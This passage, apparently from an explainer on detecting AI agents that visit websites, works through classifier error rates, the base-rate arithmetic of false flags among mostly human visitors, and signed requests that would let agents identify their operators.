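None of the classifiers misclassified a human, but this is weak evidence that they rarely mistake people for bots, because only 24 of the 600 test visits were human and those came from four people. A classifier that wrongly flagged one human visit in ten would still have about an 8% chance of making no errors on 24 independent visits. Visits by the same person resemble each other, so these 24 provide even less evidence than independent visits would.

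### How many flagged visitors are really agents?

Even a small error rate can cause many false alarms when most visitors are human. For example, suppose a detector misses 4.2% of agents and wrongly flags 4.2% of people. The 4.2% figure is Xu and Li's average error, but their study didn't measure either of these rates, since all its errors were confusions between scripts and agents.

If a site has 10,000 sessions and 5% are agents, the detector flags 479 of the 500 agents and 399 of the 9,500 people. Only about 55% of the 878 flagged sessions are agents.

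If a share p of sessions are agents and both error rates are e, the share of flagged sessions that are agents is p(1 − e) / [p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e]. The table shows how much this share varies with p and e.

| Agents among all sessions | Flags that are correct, 4.2% error | Flags that are correct, 0.5% error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19% | 67% |
| 5% | 55% | 91% |
| 20% | 85% | 98% |
| 50% | 96% | 99.5% |

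Whether 55% is good enough depends on what the site does with the visitors it flags. Showing them a CAPTCHA would take 399 people a few seconds each. Closing their accounts would seriously harm those 399 customers to catch 479 agents, many of which may be running errands as harmless as Ana's. A detector can't distinguish her agent from Ben's because it measures how a visitor clicks, not who sent the visitor.

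A site could instead ask flagged visitors to identify themselves. Meunier and Major's draft lets a server reject an unsigned request and invite the visitor to resend it with a signature. An honest agent that had merely failed to sign could then identify its operator. A person flagged by mistake has no signing key, so the site would still need to give her another way in, probably a CAPTCHA for now.
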